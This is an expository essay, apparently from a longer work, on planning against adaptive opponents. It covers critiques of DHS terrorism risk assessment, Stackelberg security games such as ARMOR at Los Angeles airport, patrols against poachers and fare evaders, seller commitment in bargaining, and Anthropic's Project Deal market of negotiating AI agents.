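Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, quote their reasoning, which is that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst knows and "there is no fundamental difference in this type of conditioning" between terrorists and natural or engineered systems.

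This position is defensible and close to the one Kadane and Larkey took on games. A chess commentator can reasonably give odds on a grandmaster's next move, even though the grandmaster will choose it carefully.

DHS also had a good argument against the alternatives. It pointed out that an attacker who always maximizes damage must know which early decisions will lead to the most damage, and that even the government's own models could not always predict this. A realistic model would have to use the consequences that attackers expect, not the true ones, and nobody has such data. It is also not easy to express a terrorist organization's aims as a single quantity to maximize.

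The National Research Council answered part of this by pointing out that if the attackers want something other than the greatest damage, the defender will do at least as well as the model predicts. That preserves the guarantee, but a government may still spend money preventing an attack that no terrorist would have thought of, much as the climber may refuse a helper who is probably reliable.

But DHS's reply doesn't address the council's example. Analysts may consider an attacker's aims carefully and still give a number that holds only for the defenses they had in mind. To compare ten defense plans, DHS would have had to ask the analysts what the attackers would do under each one.

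### Forecasts that attackers can use

Brown and Cox answer Ezell and colleagues with two examples of attackers who learn the government's forecast. (Brown had served on the review committee.) In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the government will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work, and so chooses the third. Whatever ranking the experts produce, the attacker's response to it gives the two attacks they consider most likely a probability of zero.

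In the other example, the attacker has little idea which attack would work, so he relies on the government's analysis and chooses whichever attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed. This makes the forecast self-fulfilling, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

The difference can be put in symbols that Brown and Cox do not use. Let f be a forecast and A(f) the attack probabilities after the attacker sees it. The forecast is accurate only if A(f) agrees with f. No ranking meets this condition for the first attacker and every ranking meets it for the second, so better experts can't help in either case.

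Both examples depend on information leaking to the attacker. An analyst who knew the first attacker's rule could make a second forecast, keep it private, and predict the attack perfectly. DHS classified its assessment, but the resulting defenses are harder to hide, and the National Research Council's three-stage model assumes that the main ones are too large to conceal.

In a third example, which involves no leak, an attacker waits for a day when the chance of success is at least p. The term P(success | attack) in the formula then depends on how patient the attacker is. Suppose each day's chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Attacks then succeed 75% of the time after an average wait of two days if p = 0.5, and 95% of the time after an average of ten days if p = 0.9. Experts who study only the target's weaknesses can't tell which success rate to use.

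### What the attacker can find out

Brown and Cox's main example shows how an attacker's private information can change the best defense, even if the attacker knows nothing about the government's forecast or plans. The attacker can carry out only one of two attacks and wants only to succeed. Both sides know at the start that attack A works with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6. Without a defense, a successful attack kills a million people. The government can either defend heavily against one attack, which reduces the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or divide its defenses, which reduces the deaths from either attack to 200,000.

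If the attacker learns nothing more, the government should defend only against B. This saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while dividing the defense saves an expected 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. With probability 0.6 the answer is yes, and the attacker carries it out. With probability 0.4 the answer is no, and the attacker tries A instead, which succeeds with probability 0.3. The expected number of lives saved is then

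- defending only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- dividing the defense: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

A defense against B alone saves nobody when the attacker switches to A. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can find out in advance whether each attack would work, and who prefers A if both would. The table compares the three cases. Some of the savings in its first and last rows are not in the paper but follow from the same numbers.

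| What the attacker can learn | P(attack A) | P(attack B) | Saved by defending only against B | Saved by dividing the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would change the choice | 0 | 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B would work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each would work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

The first row also covers an attacker whose research is not very informative. In Brown and Cox's example, the research changes the estimate for B from 0.6 to either 0.8 or 0.4, and the estimate for A from 0.3 to either 0.35 or 0.25. Even the lower estimate for B is above both estimates for A, so the attacker chooses B whatever the result, and the simple analysis is right.

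A small change in how much research reveals can change the best defense. Suppose that research is equally likely to raise or lower B's chance of success by δ, and reveals nothing about A. If δ is 0.29, the attacker still always chooses B, and the government should defend against it. If δ is 0.31, the attacker chooses A whenever research lowers B's chance of success, which happens half the time. Dividing the defense then saves about 484,000 lives, compared with about 410,000 for defending only against B.

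A government that does not know what the attacker can learn has a set of possible attack probabilities, called an uncertainty set. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defense that minimizes the largest expected loss over that set. In the three cases above, expected deaths are at most 144,000 if the government divides its defense, but can reach 342,000 if it defends only against B.

They also suggest that better-informed attackers can be less of a threat, and say that the risk in their example is lowest when the attacker can investigate both attacks. The probability of an attack does fall, from 1 to 0.72, because the attacker gives up if neither attack would work. But giving up doesn't reduce expected deaths, because those attacks would have failed anyway. Without any defense, expected deaths are 600,000 if the attacker learns nothing and 720,000 if the attacker can investigate B or both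 attacks.

The example is less damaging to Ezell and colleagues' principle than it may look. An event tree can include a branch for the attacker's research, and Brown and Cox agree that analysts can model what attackers may learn. The formula then gives the right answer if the analyst sets P(success | attack) for B to 1 instead of 0.6, because the attacker uses B only after learning that it will work. The mistake was to condition only on what the government knows today and ignore what the attacker may know later.

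Past data can hide private information too. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the government has records of about 2,100 attacks but does not know that elite attackers carried out some of them and ordinary attackers the rest.

| | Success rate of type A | Success rate of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
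| All attackers, as the government sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type A looks about four times as likely to succeed as type B, so the government strengthens its defenses against it. But both groups succeed more often with type B. Type A has the higher overall rate only because the elite attackers have nearly always chosen it. If the new defenses push both groups toward type B, each group's success rate will roughly double. The overall success rates of 46% and 11% accurately describe past attacks, but they do not predict what will happen when the attackers change their plans.

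### When the defense changes the attack

In the problem with attacks A and B, the defense reduces the number of deaths but not the chance that an attack succeeds. Since the attacker cares only about success, the attack probabilities depend on what the attacker learns, not on what the government does. In an invented variation, they also depend on the government's plan, because the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible and can see the defenses. This attacker cannot do any research.

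| Defense | Expected deaths from A | Expected deaths from B | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 600,000 | B |
| Only against A | 30,000 | 600,000 | B |
| Only against B | 300,000 | 60,000 | A |
| Divided | 60,000 | 120,000 | B |

Before the government has built any defenses, a good analyst would predict with certainty that the attacker will choose B. If the government treats that prediction as fixed, its best plan would look like defending only against B, with 60,000 expected deaths. But the attacker will then switch to A, and the expected deaths will be 300,000. Dividing the defense would have kept them to 120,000.

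The same error can make Little and Thiébaux's test give the wrong result. Suppose that losing more than 500,000 lives counts as a dead end. Defending only against B appears to carry no risk of a dead end, because the defense will limit the deaths if the attacker chooses B as predicted. The real risk is 0.3, and the government could have avoided it by dividing the defense.

When plans would change the probability of attack, a planner therefore needs a separate probability for each plan. If "defend only against B" is an action in an MDP, the transition function T can specify that an attack on A will follow, and solving the ordinary equation will give the right defense. An MDP is enough here, as it was for the poachers in Wildlife Preserve, because the attacker responds to the planner's earlier action by a known rule.

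### Concentrating or spreading the defense

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared how best to divide a limited resource among several sites when the danger comes from chance and when it comes from an adversary. The planner should concentrate the resource on the sites where it does the most good when the danger comes from chance, but spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites when there is an adversary. Neither approach divides the budget in proportion to some measure of each site's importance, which is a common practice.

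An invented example shows why. Without protection, a disaster would cause damage of 100 at one site and 60 at another. The government can divide 60 units of protection between the sites, and each unit reduces the possible damage at its site by 1. A storm will hit the first site with probability 0.3 or the second with probability 0.7. An attacker would choose the site with the greater remaining possible damage.

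| Units at the first and second sites | Expected damage from the storm | Damage from the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 60 | 30 | 100 |
| 50 and 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 37.5 and 22.5, in proportion to possible damage | 45 | 62.5 |

Until the second site is completely safe, each unit of protection reduces expected storm damage by 0.7 there and by 0.3 at the first site, so all the protection against storms should go to the second. Against the attacker, a unit helps only at the site that is currently more vulnerable. The government should therefore protect the first site until the two are equally vulnerable, then increase protection at both together.

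Golany and colleagues assume that protection has a linear effect, so the last unit at a site does as much good as the first. If each additional unit did less than the one before, spreading protection would often be best against storms too. They also assume that the adversary responds to how much damage is possible at each site. In Brown and Cox's problem, the attacker ignores the number of deaths, and without useful research the best defense is to concentrate on B, even though the danger comes from a person, not chance.

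### Estimating how an attacker would respond

This still leaves DHS's objection that nobody has the data to model an attacker's decisions. In adversarial risk analysis, the compromise between subjective probability and game theory, experts give ranges rather than exact figures for the attacker's aims and beliefs. Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, give an example in which the government chooses whether to defend a target, and the attacker sees the choice.

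On the attacker's scale, a failed attack is worth 0, a successful one is worth 1, and not attacking is worth u, somewhere in between. If the attacker believes that an attack would succeed with probability π, attacking is worth π, so the attacker goes ahead if π is greater than u. The government knows neither number, but it can describe its uncertainty about both. In the example, lower values of u are more likely than higher ones, with a density of 2(1 − u), so for a given π

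P(attack) = P(u < π) = 2π − π².

The government thinks π is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 if it does not defend the target, and anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 if it does. Averaging over these ranges gives a probability of attack of 0.92 without the defense and 0.43 with it. The experts still provide subjective judgments, as DHS wanted, but the probability of attack is now calculated and changes with the plan, as the National Research Council wanted.

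It is less clear that these forecasts are more accurate. Ríos Insua and colleagues report that their estimates vary far less than direct guesses about the probability of attack. But the variance they give for their method, about 0.00002, is almost exactly what sampling error would produce when a computer estimates such a probability from 10,000 random draws. This low variance shows that the calculation gives nearly the same answer each time for the same assumptions about the attacker, but those assumptions may still be wrong.

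Experts may not be good at supplying those assumptions either. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's research as evidence that expert probability judgments about political and military decisions are slightly less useful than random guesses. They use this evidence against the DHS method, but it should also reduce confidence in expert estimates of u and π. Parnell and colleagues note that bioterrorist attacks have been so rare that there is little data for checking either kind of estimate.

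## Airport patrols: choosing a schedule by game theory

DHS was helping to pay for a program that modeled attackers' decisions while it argued that nobody had the data to do so. The police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this program, ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), in August 2007 to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and in November to assign dog teams to its eight terminals. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) report in *AI for Social Impact* that the police went on using it for ten years. As far as these researchers know, it was the first working system to base security recommendations on game theory.

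*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before ARMOR, the police staffed one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and moved it through a fixed, repeating sequence of sites. Anyone who kept notes could work out which roads would have no checkpoint on a given date.

### Two terminals and one patrol

In an invented example, one patrol can cover one of two terminals. Attacks succeed only where there is no patrol, and a successful attack causes a loss of 3 at the first terminal and 1 at the second. A planner who thinks the two terminals are equally likely targets will always cover the first and expect to lose 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. But an attacker who has watched the patrol will strike the second terminal, causing a loss of 1.

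Suppose instead that the patrol covers the first terminal with probability x, with a new random draw each day. An attack then costs 3(1 − x) on average at the first terminal and x at the second. An attacker who wants to do the most damage chooses whichever is larger. Raising x lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

3(1 − x) = x, so x = 0.75.

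Covering the first terminal 75% of the time therefore holds the expected loss to 0.75, whatever the attacker does. Knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker, as long as each day's random choice stays secret.

The patrol must choose the right odds as well as randomize. If it tossed a fair coin, the first terminal would be unguarded half the time, and an attack there would cause an average loss of 1.5. That is worse than always covering the first terminal.

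This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a policy, and the other, the follower, observes it and then responds. In a Stackelberg security game, the leader is a defender with too few patrols to cover every target, and the follower is an attacker. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible schedule, then chooses the schedule that gives the defender the best result after that response.

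Little and Thiébaux did not design their test for problems like this, and applying it here gives the wrong answer. Suppose any successful attack counts as a dead end. If the two terminals are equally likely targets, the risk is 1/2 wherever the patrol goes. The dead end is then unavoidable, so the problem is not probabilistically interesting, and the planner may as well cover the same terminal every day. An attacker who notices will succeed every time, while a daily coin toss would keep the risk at 1/2. The Stackelberg model avoids this mistake because the planner's action is the whole schedule, including its odds. Each value of x then has its own attack probabilities, as each defense plan did in the bioterrorism example.

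### Attackers with aims of their own

In the two-terminal example, the attacker gains what the defender loses. The developers of ARMOR did not assume this, because an attacker may benefit from publicity even if the police catch him. When the two sides' aims are not directly opposed, a commitment can also change what the follower wants to do. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, the first full account of the system, illustrates this with the following payoffs, listing the leader's first.

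| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both move at once, the leader plays A, which gives the leader more than B does whether the follower plays C or D. The follower expects this and plays C, so the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to B, the follower prefers D and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to a coin toss between A and B, the follower still prefers D, and the leader gets 3.5 on average.

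The leader can do slightly better than that. If it plays A with probability p, the follower expects a payoff of p from C and 2(1 − p) from D, so it prefers D when p is below 2/3. The leader's payoff is then 3 + p, which approaches 3.67 as p approaches 2/3. At exactly 2/3 the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.67 if the follower plays D but only 1.67 if it plays C. The usual solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, but a real leader would keep p slightly below 2/3.

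This fragility is common. When the best commitment is randomized, it usually leaves the follower indifferent between responses, so a small error about the follower's payoffs can change which response they choose. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) treats this as a general dichotomy for strong Stackelberg commitments.

### How ARMOR makes a schedule

In the largest game for the dog teams, the police had 784 possible ways to assign the teams, and the attacker had eight possible targets. The developers asked airport security experts how much the police would lose, and the attacker gain, from an attack on each target. They linked these payoffs to the number of lives at risk, which depends on how many passengers are in each area at each time of day.

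The police do not know whether they face terrorists, smugglers or petty criminals, so ARMOR includes several types of attacker. Let p(l) be the probability of type l, and let j_l(x) be the target that type l likes best when the police follow schedule x. ARMOR solves

max over x of Σ p(l) · R_l(x, j_l(x)),

where the sum runs over the types and R_l is the expected payoff to the police. The experts still supply probabilities, but for types of attacker and not for attacks. If the schedule changes, the predicted attacks change with it, as the National Research Council wanted.

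The result is a set of odds, from which the program draws a schedule. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which the police can staff two of three checkpoints, and the third, C, matters much less than A and B. The program might choose A and B 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint if they have specific intelligence, and the program warns them when this would distort the odds too much.

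Other agencies soon adopted similar systems. The Federal Air Marshal Service began using one in 2009 to assign marshals to flights, and the Coast Guard used another to protect ferries in New York, Boston and Houston. More recent proposals include *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) and *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026), which suggests using these games to allocate oversight of AI systems. The 2026 paper also notes that researchers have extended them to cybersecurity, fisheries, audits and traffic enforcement.

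### Why the airport cannot settle the matter

Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with uniform ones, which give every terminal the same probability. For one Friday, a uniform schedule with six dog teams gave the police an expected payoff of −1.47, while ARMOR's schedule with only three gave 1.37. These figures come from the model and depend on its payoffs being right and on attackers responding as it predicts. Under those assumptions, ARMOR's schedule is the best one for a given number of teams, so it could not have done worse than a uniform schedule with the same number. Doing better with half as many teams was not guaranteed, but a uniform schedule is easy to improve on, as the coin toss between the two terminals shows.

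The record from the airport is encouraging but hard to interpret. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, including 22 guns in one stop. Perrault and colleagues report that seizures of guns and drugs rose after the police adopted the program. But Taylor and colleagues mention that a larger security budget had allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once instead of one, which would have raised seizures under almost any schedule. Nobody knows how many weapons got through. More seizures may not even be a good sign, since a schedule that deterred smugglers would reduce them.

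Terrorist attacks are too rare to show whether ARMOR works. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers would strike the airport once every 20 years on average, and that ARMOR halves this rate. The chance of ten years without an attack is then about 61% without the program and 78% with it, so ten years without an attack would be only weak evidence that it works. Taylor and colleagues add that deterrence is generally impossible to measure, that much of the data is secret, and that switching the system off on some days for comparison might be unethical.

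Researchers may have to measure observers' ratings of security instead, as in an exercise on the Los Angeles Metro described in *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014). Eighty officers patrolled ten stations, first on schedules that people had written and then on game-theoretic ones. Observers filled in a questionnaire about security every half hour and gave the game-theoretic schedules higher scores on 11 of 12 statements. But there was only one session of each kind, the officers had already practiced by the second, and nobody played the attacker.

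### Volunteers, train passengers and drunk drivers

Laboratory games at least include an opponent. Taylor and colleagues describe experiments in which volunteers tried to steal gold from pirates, who stood in for the airport police. The volunteers knew the payoffs and earned money based on their results. In some versions they also knew the odds that the pirates would guard each place, and in others they knew little or nothing about those odds. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform ones in every version. The volunteers responded to the defense, but they may not think like terrorists, and the comparison was again with a uniform schedule.

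Fare evasion is common enough to measure in the field. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of patrol schedules on the Los Angeles Metro over 21 weekdays. Officers followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days. On the other 10, they had uniform random schedules, which they could adjust using their own judgment.

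| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Evaders caught | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Evaders caught per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from the other two. Officers caught 63% more evaders on game-theoretic schedules, almost entirely because they checked 59% more passengers. The schedules sent them to busier trains and stations, which a planner could do without treating passengers as opponents. The researchers ask whether officers would have done as well by always going to the most crowded places, but did not have time to test this. They expect passengers would eventually learn such a routine, but 21 days is too short to tell whether they would.

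The Metro scheduler combined three ways of handling uncertainty. It modeled passengers as opponents who respond to the schedule, and patrol delays as chance events in an MDP. Earlier schedules had failed because officers kept stopping for late trains or medical emergencies. Nobody knew how long delays would last, so the researchers also generated several MDPs with different delays and chose the policy with the best worst-case result across them. Officers on the game-theoretic schedules fell behind 18 times during the test, and each time a phone app gave them a new plan starting from where they were.

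A randomized trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan provides better evidence that opponents learn. The trial covered 183 police stations in 11 districts, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports that some stations kept their sobriety checkpoint at the best location and others rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. The researchers also found clear evidence that drivers learned where the checkpoints were and responded strategically.

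A fixed checkpoint at the best location is like a patrol that always covers the first terminal, and the trial shows that this can fail badly in practice. The trial also measured harm rather than arrests, so it avoids the problem with the airport's gun seizures. It did not test a schedule from a Stackelberg game, but the researchers used their estimates of how drivers learn to design a better policy. In the trial's registry entry, Banerjee (2017) reports that this policy puts half of all checks on roads that had less crime to begin with.

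### Poachers

Rangers in Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park remove more than a thousand snares a year, so researchers can learn from poachers' past behavior. A system called PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) predicts the risk of poaching in each square kilometer from features such as terrain, animal density and earlier patrols. It then plans patrol routes from those predictions.

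Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, tested the predictions in Murchison Falls and in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary. They sent rangers to areas with few past patrols, without telling them which areas PAWS rated as risky. The table shows how many of the square-kilometer cells the rangers searched had signs of poaching.

| Trial | High predicted risk | Medium | Low |
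|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, late 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, early 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, December 2018 to January 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, February to March 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | None |

In Murchison Falls, rangers walked farther per cell in the high-risk areas, which may explain some of the difference. In Srepok, they searched low-risk areas about as thoroughly as high-risk ones and still found nothing there. This is good evidence that PAWS can predict where poachers set snares, but it isn't evidence for the game-theoretic part of the system, because the rangers tested the predictions, not the patrol routes. The results support Kadane and Larkey's approach, at least where people leave plenty of evidence of their habits.

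### Wrong payoffs and imperfect attackers

The most common objection to ARMOR is that the payoffs are guesses. Taylor and colleagues accept that the payoffs are estimates and that arbitrary changes to them can produce arbitrary changes in the schedule. In one check, they multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedules for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and the schedule for two changed slightly. This is mildly reassuring, but multiplying every loss by the same number doesn't test for mistakes about the targets' relative importance, which would be more serious.

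Guesses about what the attacker wants can do even more harm. Suppose the defender in the two-terminal example believes that the attacker values both terminals equally and so will attack whichever one the patrol covers less often. The defender could then cover the first terminal 51% of the time, expecting an attack on the second and a loss of only 0.51. But if the attacker wants to do the most damage, they will attack the first terminal, and the expected loss will be 3 × 0.49 = 1.47.

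The 75% schedule limits the loss to 0.75 whatever the attacker wants, so the defender needs to know only its own losses. It also works if the attacker never observes the schedule, which is possible. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges legitimate concerns about whether the Stackelberg model is always appropriate. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's aims can therefore choose this guarantee, but gives up the chance to steer the attacker.

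There are also less drastic remedies. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) addresses attackers who reason imperfectly or have seen only part of the schedule. The defender can allow for such mistakes simply by leaving a margin. If the attacker does value the terminals equally but may misjudge the difference between them by up to 0.1, the defender can cover the first terminal slightly more than 55% of the time. The attacker will still choose the second terminal, though the expected loss rises from 0.51 to about 0.55. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) cites many later variants, including ones for payoffs known only within a range and for attackers who dislike risk.

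A guarantee has its own cost, because it gives up the chance to profit from an opponent's mistakes. Researchers often model those mistakes with quantal response, an idea that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. If target i is worth u_i to the attacker, then

P(attack i) = exp(λ · u_i) / Σ exp(λ · u_j).

At λ = 0 the attacker chooses a target at random, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best one. The next table shows this for an attacker who wants to do the most damage at the two terminals.

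| Time at the first terminal | Loss if attacks are random (λ = 0) | Loss if the attacker makes errors (λ = 1) | Loss if the attacker makes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 88% | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.50 |

If λ is 1, the best schedule covers the first terminal about 88% of the time. Compared with the 75% schedule, it reduces the loss by 0.06 against the attacker it was made for, but increases it by 0.13 against one who makes no errors. Taylor and colleagues report that newer schedules designed to exploit people's weaknesses beat ARMOR's against some of the volunteers. This supports using such schedules where λ can be estimated, as it can with poachers. An airport has almost no data on how terrorists choose their targets, and those who plan for months may make few errors, so the 75% schedule is the better choice there.

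A model of an error-prone attacker can also make a defense more cautious. It gives every target some chance of attack, so the defender can't leave one exposed just because a perfectly rational attacker would slightly prefer another. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) proposes using quantal response, a model of this kind, to protect against having the wrong model of the attacker.

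## Negotiation: a partner who knows that you will try again

Unlike airport police and an attacker, who want opposite things, a buyer and a seller usually both want a deal and disagree only about the price. But a buyer who expects the seller to replan after a refusal has a reason to refuse. Little and Thiébaux's test doesn't account for this. Bargaining looks like Blocksworld under the test, because a refusal does little damage and isn't a dead end as long as another round remains. The seller still has the goods, and so could ask the price that looks best and replan if the buyer says no.

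### Asking 50 and then 25

In an invented example, a seller has two rounds to sell one item. The item is worth nothing to the seller. Its value v to the buyer, which only the buyer knows, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Both value a payoff in the second round at 90% of the same payoff in the first.

Suppose the seller treats a refusal as a matter of chance, and so assumes that the buyer will accept any price up to v. A price p then sells with probability 1 − p/100 and brings in p(1 − p/100) on average, which is highest at p = 50. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that v is below 50, repeats the calculation for values from 0 to 50, and asks 25. The seller expects this plan to bring in

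0.5 × 50 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 25 ≈ 30.6.

A buyer who foresees the cut compares v − 50, the gain from accepting, with 0.9(v − 25), the gain from waiting. Accepting is better only if

v − 50 ≥ 0.9(v − 25), which means v ≥ 275.

No buyer values the item that highly. Even a buyer with v = 100 gains 50 by accepting and 67.5 by waiting. Every buyer therefore refuses 50, three-quarters of them later accept 25, and the seller gets 0.9 × 0.75 × 25, or about 16.9.

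If the seller can make a binding promise never to go below 50, the buyer gains nothing by waiting. Half of all buyers accept at once, and the seller gets 25 on average.

A seller who understands the buyer but can't make such a promise ends up in between. Let w be the lowest value at which a buyer accepts the first price. After a refusal, the seller faces values from 0 to w and will ask w/2. A buyer with value w must be indifferent between accepting and waiting, so the first price is w − 0.9(w − w/2) = 0.55w. The seller's revenue is then

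0.55w(1 − w/100) + 0.9 × w²/400,

which is highest at w ≈ 84.6. The seller asks 46.5 and then 42.3, and gets 23.3. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the same figures for this model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Seller | First price | Second price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats refusal as chance, and is right | 50 | 25 | 30.6 |
| Treats refusal as chance, but the buyer foresees the cut | 50 | 25 | 16.9 |
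| Expects the buyer to foresee a cut, but cannot commit | 46.5 | 42.3 | 23.3 |
| Commits to 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Planning both rounds together would not fix the replanner's mistake. A seller who solved them together as an MDP, still treating refusals as chance, would ask 64.5 and then 32.3. That seller would expect to earn 32.3 but would earn 19.7, because again every buyer would wait. Both sellers take a refusal as proof that v is low, but it carries no information about v because every buyer refuses.

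The test's fourth assumption, that the odds do not depend on the planner's policy, fails here. A buyer who expects the second price to be 50 accepts a first price of 50 half the time. A buyer who expects a cut to 48 accepts it 32% of the time, and one who expects a cut to 44 never accepts it. So no single probability that the buyer accepts 50 can be correct for all three plans.

Being able to replan also hurts the seller in this example. That cannot happen in an MDP, where an extra option never makes the best policy worse because the planner can ignore it. A seller who could make only one offer would get 25, but the chance to make another lowers that to 23.3 at best.

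The test would not detect this loss, which is in the price, because it concerns whether a planner reaches its goal. If the goal is just to sell, the replanner does better than the committed seller, succeeding 75% of the time instead of 50%. The robot looking for a cup would have saved some steps by using the probabilities, but the seller who solved the MDP used them and still lost money.

Keeping records can make matters worse. After many such sales, the seller's records show that nobody pays 50 and three-quarters of buyers pay 25. A seller who took this as a fact about demand would open at 25 next time and cut to 12.5 after a refusal. Buyers who foresaw the new cut would all wait for it, and revenue would fall to 0.9 × 0.875 × 12.5, or about 9.8.

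### Sellers who compete with themselves

The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972). A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates it with the US government as the only seller of federal land. The government first sells at the price that earns a monopolist the most, and is then tempted to cut the price repeatedly for the remaining buyers. Buyers anticipate this and wait, so the government's current sales compete with its future ones. Coase conjectured that if a seller can change the price often enough, the price falls to cost "in the twinkling of an eye", as Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026) quotes him.

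Two rounds are too few to show this collapse, so the next table extends the example to more rounds, using figures from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. The seller understands the buyers but cannot commit. A seller who could commit would earn 25 in every case.

| Number of rounds | Revenue if the next round counts for 90% | Revenue if the next round counts for 99% |
|---|---|---|
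| 2 | 23.3 | 24.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| 50 | 12.0 | 15.8 |
| 200 | 12.0 | 5.8 |

With only two rounds, patience helps the seller. When buyers lose almost nothing by waiting, most hold out for the last offer, but the seller has no reason to make that offer low. A deadline that both sides believe in can therefore give the seller most of the benefit of a promise. With 200 rounds, the deadline is too far away to matter, and patient buyers take most of the gain.

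Selling many goods at once can also replace a promise not to revise the offer. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (Whitmeyer, 2026) considers a seller with many goods, each independently worth either a high or a low amount to the buyer. The total value is nearly predictable even though the value of a single good is hard to guess, so the seller can offer the whole collection for slightly less than its expected value with little risk of a refusal. If the number of goods grows fast enough compared with the players' patience, the seller gets almost the full average value of each good without any commitment. If the seller can revise offers very quickly compared with the number of goods, it gets only the low value for each good.

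All these results assume that buyers look ahead, and many don't. In the two-price example, if a share s of buyers foresee the cut and the rest accept any price up to v, asking 50 and then 25 brings in 30.6 − 13.75s on average. That is more than the 25 from a fixed price when s is below about 41%.

Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, study such a mixture of naive and sophisticated buyers when a seller offers the same buyer a new unit of a product each round. With two rounds and evenly spread values, if fewer than about 63% of buyers are sophisticated, the seller does well by aiming at naive buyers and lowering the price over time. Above that share, the seller starts low and raises the price, and earns less. Adding a few naive buyers to a fully sophisticated population can reduce revenue further, because some refusals are then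 honest and a sophisticated buyer can pretend to have a low value more convincingly.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which language models bargained over real goods on people's behalf. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Most interviews took less than ten minutes. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

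Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, using either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

| Run | Model for each participant | Visible to participants while it ran | Goods changed hands afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opus | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus or Haiku, with equal odds | Yes | No |
| C | Opus or Haiku, with equal odds | No | No |
| D | Opus | No | No |

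The participants learned which run was real only after completing a survey about all four. In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. On the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Across all 782 deals, after adjusting for differences between items, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial because half of all items sold for $12 or less. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages cover different items, and the estimated effect of the buyer's model explains less than half of the gap.

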